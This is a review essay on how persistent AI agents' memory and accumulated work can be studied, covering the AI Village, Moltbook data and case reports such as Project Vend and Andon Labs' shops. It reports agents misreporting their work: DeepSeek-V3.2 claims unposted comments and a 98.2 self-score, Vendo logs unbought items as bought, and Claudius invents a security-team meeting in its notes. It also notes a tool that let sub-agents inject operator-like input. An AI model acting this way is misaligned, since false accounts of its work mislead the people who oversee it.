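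Nobody reported testing whether the agents' memories worked better after the change. Staff could have asked the same questions about past work before and after it, as AgingBench does. Some agents tested their new systems that day, and Opus 4.7 found defects this way, but a test on the first day can't show whether an agent will still consult its outside store a month later. Some agents also risked losing anything they had stored on GitHub, because their accounts had been banned by 22 June.

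Larger memory stores weren't necessarily more reliable. By late August, Claude Opus 4.6 had built a "memory palace" with 44,363 rooms for events, conversations and reflections. The AI Village team compares it to a hall of mirrors because many of the memories were distorted or missing.

### Results that built up over four months

From 6 July to 6 November 2026, most agents each worked on one goal of their own, so this period is the Village's best test of accumulated work. Claude Opus 5 arrived on 24 July and began with word puzzles. A human soon moved it to mathematics, where it looked for counterexamples to conjectures, many of them computer-generated. According to AI Digest's account, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote, it had seven disproofs by that first evening, 197 by the end of August and 481 by the end of the period.

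Earlier work clearly affected later work. Opus 5 kept an automatic check against repeating itself, and in October it reported that the check had stopped it for the 46th time, because it had already disproved the next two conjectures on its list. It also publicly withdrew results that failed. On 1 or 2 September it announced its 200th disproof, then had to retract it because it had ignored a lesson in its own notes. The automatic check prevented repeated work, while the written lesson failed to prevent a mistake. This supports Opus 4.7's idea, though these are only two incidents.

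Its disproofs are also better evidence than a rising count, because anyone can run the scripts that verify them, and other agents routinely did. Four agents ran the script for one result without finding a problem, while two that read the code found two defects. Gemini 3.8 Flash's count passed 54,000 "jobs" and GLM-5.2's passed 81,000 "wellbeing patterns", but those totals show almost nothing about whether the later items were useful.

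It is less clear that experience made Opus 5 more productive. It averaged nearly five disproofs a day from early August to mid-October, then about three and a half until the goal ended. Opus 5 may have disproved the easiest conjectures first, so a steady rate could hide improvement. But it disproved seven on the first evening, which suggests that much of its ability didn't depend on accumulated memory. Running a new copy of Opus 5 on the same remaining conjectures in November would have provided a good comparison.

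A smaller problem was that new instructions could arrive while an agent was updating its memory. Experiments with neatly separated sessions would miss this. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 5* reproduces a memory file in which the agent tells itself to reread recent messages before claiming a task, because twice in a row a new instruction had arrived while it was consolidating its memory.

### What posting records from Moltbook can show

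The AI Village follows a few dozen agents closely. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that resembles Reddit, lets observers see many more agents, but in less detail. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) describes the site shortly after it appeared, when many of its users were OpenClaw agents. Early posts discussed security holes in OpenClaw and what it was like for an agent to switch from Claude to Kimi, and some promoted cryptocurrency scams.

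*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a public record built by repeatedly querying Moltbook's API and saving the profiles, posts, comments and communities it returned. The documented release covers 78 days, from 27 January to 14 April 2026, and contains 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments. The posts come from 175,886 agents, an average of about 15 each, so a typical account probably offers little material for studying change over time.

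Even basic statistics about the site depend on which dataset a researcher uses. The archive has fewer than half as many comments as posts, so most of its posts have no recorded reply. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) uses another public dataset, which has 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments, more than six per post. The two may cover different dates, but a difference this large suggests that at least one is missing a lot of material. A researcher would need to rule out missing comments before using the archive alone to argue that agents ignore each other.

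Sampling can also affect the results. The study of agent pairs used only posts with between 5 and 150 comments, from 15 communities chosen because they had a lot of discussion. That makes sense for studying relationships between agents, which requires conversations, but the sample can't show how often an agent posts and gets no answer.

Memory is hard to study from the posts mainly because they don't include the files that shaped them. The same study notes that the released data lacks the agents' internal prompts. An OpenClaw agent could keep the same tone and interests for 78 days because of its identity file, without remembering anything it had posted. It could also ignore other agents' reactions because the file told it what to care about, or because it never saved those reactions. A sudden change is just as ambiguous, because the agent or its owner may have edited the file, or the owner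 may have installed a new model.

Alisch and colleagues swapped agents' personas and memories and found that both can shape an agent's behaviour. Their results don't show how much either matters on Moltbook, where owners write very different identity files and some agents may save hardly anything. To find out, researchers would need some owners to share dated copies of their agents' files, and ideally to change one file at a time.

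Human involvement also makes the posts harder to interpret. On Moltbook, which Gautam and colleagues describe as populated exclusively by AI agents, an owner can choose an agent's model, write its identity file and tell it what to post. The cryptocurrency scams probably served some human's interests. An account that argues for the same cause every day may be following its own long-term plan or a daily instruction from its owner, and the archive would look the same either way. The number of accounts can also overstate the number of independent cases, because one person may run several agents with nearly identical instructions.

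People also influence the agents in the Village, but its transcripts record what staff said and when. A researcher can therefore see that a person, not the agent, decided to move Opus 5 to mathematics.

### Realism and control

Observing agents in public reveals problems that few people would think to build into a test. In September 2026, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2's tool for running commands was failing without an error message. The agent reported posting seven comments to software maintainers, but none had appeared online. It gave itself a score of 98.2, which fell to about 30 after another agent checked. Account bans, email filters and unanswered requests for help also affected what the Village's agents achieved, as they might in a real job.

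A drawback of observing agents this way is that too many things change at once. Between the spring and autumn of 2026, the Village got new models and different rules, ran for longer each day, and changed which other agents each agent worked alongside. Staff also asked all the agents to check whether their work served their goals, and switched off an automatic system that prompted idle agents to act. An improvement in an agent's work over those months could have come from any of these changes.

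The Village could regain some experimental control without losing much realism by also running agents without their memory, as *Continual Learning Bench* does, and comparing the results. The start of a new goal would be a convenient time to run two copies of an agent in separate rooms, one with its memory and one without.

Companies that sell models have records of far more agents than the Village or Moltbook, but usage records often track units smaller than an agent, such as the assignments in OpenAI's figures on its own researchers. To study change in one agent, a company would have to link that agent's sessions over months and record when the agent's model, memory and permissions changed. It could do this most easily in its own products, where it controls the harness. When a customer runs the harness, the company may see only separate requests and have no reliable way to tell whether two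 of them came from one agent with a long memory or from two agents with similar instructions.

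## Case reports of single agents at work

Someone who runs a single agent has no trouble linking its sessions, because they all pass through one machine or one shop. Several such operators have published case reports describing what one agent did over a period of work, usually with some counts and a few detailed episodes. Doctors write similar reports about individual patients, mainly to record that something can happen.

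One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. With good logs, a case report can also show how the event happened, such as which note the agent read before it acted. But it can't show how often other agents do the same, because people tend to write up the interesting cases. It can also rarely show why the agent acted as it did, because nobody ran the same agent through the same weeks with one thing changed.

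### One researcher's agent

In *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, Alzahrani (2026), a physician and public health researcher, describes using an agent from 31 January to 25 May 2026 for manuscripts, teaching material, software and administration. The agent runs on OpenClaw, takes instructions through the chat service Discord, and has memory files, scheduled jobs and several specialised roles. The logs show activity on 96 of those 115 days, but the true number may be higher because the recoverable logs start on 2 February.

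Alzahrani organises the data with a framework called PARE-M, for Persistent Agentic Research Environment Measurement. Every figure must come with a numerator, a denominator, a time window and a rule for computing it. These are the framework's seven measures and their values in the study:

| Measure | How it is calculated | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Active-day fraction | Days with at least one logged event, divided by calendar days | 0.835 |
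| Record count | Log records left after removing duplicates | 75,671 |
| Active time | Sum of the gaps between events, each capped at 30 minutes | 579.7 hours |
| Cache dominance | Share of tokens read from a provider's cache of earlier text (1–25 May only) | 82.9% |
| Output rate | Completed work noted in memory, per active day | 5.02 (482 in total) |
| Governance rate | Failures, checks, corrections and new rules noted in memory, per active day | 9.26 (889 in total) |
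| Breadth | Number of kinds of work product | 10 |

The rules make it possible to see how much each number depends on a choice. For events at times $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and a cap of $c$, active time is

$$T_c = \sum_i \min(t_{i+1} - t_i,\ c)$$

When the gaps between events are added up and each gap is capped, events at 9:00, 9:10 and 12:00 total 40 minutes with a 30-minute cap and 70 minutes with a 60-minute cap. In Alzahrani's data, doubling the cap raised the total from 580 to 674 hours.

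The counts of outputs and corrections are weaker because they come from a keyword search of memory entries. "Fixed" can mark a finished piece of work as well as a correction, so one repaired bug may raise both totals. The agent also writes many of the entries itself, so taking more notes will make it appear to produce more. The governance rate is especially hard to interpret because it rises when the agent makes more mistakes or when the researcher checks its work more carefully. Alzahrani warns in the supplement against using the 889 events as a rate until someone has sorted them by type, but does so in the main text.

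By the end of the study, the workspace held 502 memory-related files, and the logs contained 8,059 messages from the user and 23,710 from the agent. These totals don't show how many of the files the agent read again.

Alzahrani treats the high share of cached tokens as a sign that persisted context was central to the work. I would expect a high share from almost any agent that makes many tool calls, because the harness resends the growing text to the model at each step, even if nothing survives the session. The share was 84% for tokens sent through OpenAI's Codex and 35% for those sent to Anthropic, so it partly depends on the provider.

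Alzahrani acknowledges that active hours are not hours of human labour, that file counts don't measure quality, and that the study can't estimate an effect on productivity. Message volume didn't indicate a lighter workload for the researcher, because the range of delegated work also grew. Alzahrani still concludes that the agent expanded the researcher's capacity. The data don't establish this, because they include no record of Alzahrani's output before January and no systematic count of abandoned work. The counts do show sustained use across many kinds of task.

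### Springdrift

Alzahrani's counts give little information about what the agent carried from one day to the next. Brady (2026) gives more detail in *Springdrift*, which describes a 23-day deployment in which the agent operated on 19 days. Springdrift is a harness for a single long-lived agent. Its ten append-only stores include a narrative of each work cycle, facts, tasks, emails, and past problems with their outcomes. Before each cycle, the harness also adds a short status report to the prompt with the time, overdue jobs and recent failures, so the agent sees these without searching for them.

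Web chat, email and scheduled jobs all feed the same stores. On 29 March the agent answered an email and referred to a conversation from that morning's web chat, though nobody had told it that the two were connected. On 18 March it compared the failures of its coding sub-agent on different days and sorted them into three types. Three days later it noticed that a tool let sub-agents insert text into the main agent's input as if the operator had typed it. A check confirmed the fault, and a safer mechanism replaced the tool.

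Brady's main claim is that an operator can reconstruct any past decision from the logs, and the paper gives one example. At 11:05 on 28 March, a safety check passed an incoming message with a score of zero. A classifier rated the message as complex and sent it to Claude Opus 4.6. Over the next 56 seconds, the agent made six model calls and five tool calls. It wrote a memory, inspected one earlier cycle, listed the recent ones, inspected another and wrote a second memory. It read 40,756 tokens and wrote 189. An auditor can recover all this from files without access to the running agent. By default, the system saves its complete state every five minutes, so an operator can go back to an earlier day.

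This is close to the record that Ding and colleagues want for state with serious consequences, though it shows what the agent read and did but not why the model chose that answer. Brady says that the agent diagnosed a bug in its own infrastructure in this cycle, but elsewhere dates the diagnosis to 15 March. The agent may have returned to the bug, or one of the dates may be wrong. Brady plans to release redacted logs, which might resolve the discrepancy.

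Brady calls the evidence anecdotal because it comes from one agent with one operator, and the system was not tested with parts removed. Brady searched the 494 narrative entries for words related to diagnosis, found 98, and chose five episodes to illustrate what the design makes possible. Nobody rigorously checked how accurate the agent's diagnoses were. Five good diagnoses could come from an agent that is usually right about its own faults or from one that raises many false alarms.

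The outcome figures have a similar problem. Of the 494 entries, 77.5% record a success and only 2.8% a failure, but a component of Springdrift writes those entries, so the figures are largely the system's assessments of its own work. Brady also used seven models and adjusted the safety thresholds during the deployment. The deployment was too short for some parts of the memory to matter. The system halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days, so after 23 days a fact from the first day still had 59% of its original confidence.

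### Project Vend

A shop's profit or loss is a harsher measure of an agent's success than the agent's own notes. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, which had already built the simulated version, supplied the set-up and restocked the fridge. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted into its context window.

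The shop lost money, and Claudius sometimes failed to stick to its decisions. An employee asked why Claudius gave staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the substantial challenges of this phase.

The notes could also be false. On 1 April 2025, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes later described a meeting with Anthropic's security team in which it learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. No such meeting took place. After giving this explanation to staff, Claudius went back to normal. The invented memory may have helped it to recover, but Anthropic doesn't know what started or ended the episode.

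The second phase went much better. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up from December, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end. But a great deal had changed since the first phase:

| Part of the system | What changed |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Records | Software for tracking customers and orders; an inventory that always shows what each item cost |
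| Tools | A web browser, reminders, and payment links that let Claudius collect money before ordering |
| Procedures | Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before answering a product request |
| Other agents | A chief executive called Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker called Clothius |
| Customers | Staff grew tired of pressing for discounts; shops opened in New York and London |

Any of these could explain part of the gain. Suppose Claudius stopped selling tungsten cubes below cost. The newer model might have been better at arithmetic, the inventory might have shown it the cost at the right moment, or its customers might have stopped haggling. Anthropic thinks the required procedures were among the most effective changes and compares them to institutional memory. This is plausible and fits the experience of agents in the AI Village, but nobody tested the procedures without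 the other changes. Anthropic also says there was no clean break between the phases, because it kept changing the set-up.

Comparing the shop before and after Seymour Cash became chief executive can be misleading. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit cost the shop the entire sale. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money in spite of Cash.

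Anthropic had machines in three cities, so it could, for example, have installed the new model in New York a month before London and compared the two. It did let Wall Street Journal reporters try the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. That was closer to a controlled test, but the two set-ups differed in many ways, and the reporters were trying to break them.

The December report covers the latest phase on Anthropic's site, and news since then has not included figures. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the office machine had been doing so well after six months that it was "a bit boring", and doubted that people could do much better. The same article describes a related agent, Vendo, which took orders for a conference, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and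 then ordered everything the night before.

### Later shops run by agents

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. Luna had $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

Luna had written a handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would lead to a written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna formally recorded only six of these, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article in The Decoder. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory. But Luna applied the rules once staff told it to do a deep search of its memory,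 so the text was probably still there and Luna had failed to retrieve it. A copy of the memory from before the search would show whether the text was there, which matters because a retrieval failure and a lost rule need different repairs.

Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna, the AI that headlines said had fired someone, first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting from staff. Andon Labs, the legal employer, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The dismissal seems well established, because another employee at the shop confirmed it to Pirate Wires for *the first human fired by ai*. It is much less clear how much of the decision was Luna's. The model Luna ran on is also uncertain, since Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. If Andon Labs changed the model between the writing of the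 handbook and the dismissal, that might help explain why Luna stopped using the handbook.

Andon Labs has a commercial interest in these stories. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. 유 (2026), in *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집*, reports that the company opened a waiting list in November for Pion, a platform for businesses run by agents. This interest doesn't make the accounts false, and a report that a manager forgot its own handbook would be an odd choice for marketing.

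Andon Labs' newest project, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had three models each run five online businesses from 30 November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude's five businesses made 11 of the 12 sales and lost about $203 each, according to the project's results page. As in the simulated shops, an agent could rank well by doing very little. Fifteen businesses with the same rules are a better basis for comparing models than one shop, but 77 hours is too short to learn much about memory.

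### Who kept the record and who judged it

| Case | Who kept the record | Who judged the work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzahrani's agent | The harness, and notes by the agent and the researcher | The researcher, using keyword rules | Abandoned work, earlier productivity and the quality of outputs |
| Springdrift | The system's own logs | The system labelled outcomes and its developer chose the episodes | The accuracy of most diagnoses, and runs without parts of the system |
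| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | The same companies, apart from the newspaper's test | Full logs, a complete dated list of changes, and the effect of each change |

In all three cases the people who built or ran the system also judged it. Alzahrani admits to being the user, designer, data source, analyst and beneficiary at once. An outside observer would have less reason to judge the system favourably, but would know less about what the agent was supposed to do.

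Of these case reports, Project Vend is the most open about failure. This makes it more believable in one respect, since a company gains little by inventing embarrassing stories about its own model. But those stories are also funny, and a dull failure, such as an agent that slowly stops following up on late deliveries, might never appear in a blog post. Andon Labs says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its network was small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand, so the companies could have counted such failures and reported, for example, the number of broken promises per hundred orders.

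### What a case report should publish

At a minimum, a useful report on one agent should include:

- A dated list of every change to the model, harness, instructions, memory system and permissions. Springdrift used seven models and Project Vend three, and neither account lets a reader match each result to the model behind it.
- Every job the agent started, including those it abandoned, with the rule for counting them. PARE-M's insistence on denominators is a good basis for this.
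- Every human intervention, with who raised the matter, what they told the agent and who took the final action.
- Copies of the memory at fixed dates, and a log of what the agent read before its main decisions.
- The rule for choosing the episodes, written before anyone searches the logs for good ones, and the number of episodes that fit it.
- An outsider's verdict on a random sample of the work.

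A record of human interventions matters most when a company presents an agent as independent. Readers asked for logs that would separate Luna's decisions from those of people. Luna replied in *On Running a Real Business*, describing a week in which it approved orders and changed staff schedules without human approval, and reported a broken checkout tool to its board. This account can't replace the logs, particularly since Luna had trouble keeping track of its own handbook.

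An independent check of Springdrift's recorded outcomes need not take long. If an outside reviewer read 50 of the 494 entries, chosen at random, and disagreed with the recorded outcome in five, the true rate of disagreement would probably lie between about 3% and 22%. That range is wide, but it would help readers judge how far to trust the 77.5% success rate.

Privacy limits what an operator can release. Alzahrani's logs contain passwords and collaborators' unpublished work, so the plan is to publish a list of events without identifying details, and the scripts that process it. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check that list against the original logs.

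None of this would establish causes, but saved copies of an agent's state make some easy experiments possible. Brady could restore Springdrift to the morning of 18 March, remove the records of earlier coding failures, and see whether the agent still sorts the failures into the same three types. Repeating this ten times with the records and ten times without them would show whether that diagnosis depended on memory. A shop can't bring back the same customers for a second run, so its owner would have to make changes one at a time while the shop was open.
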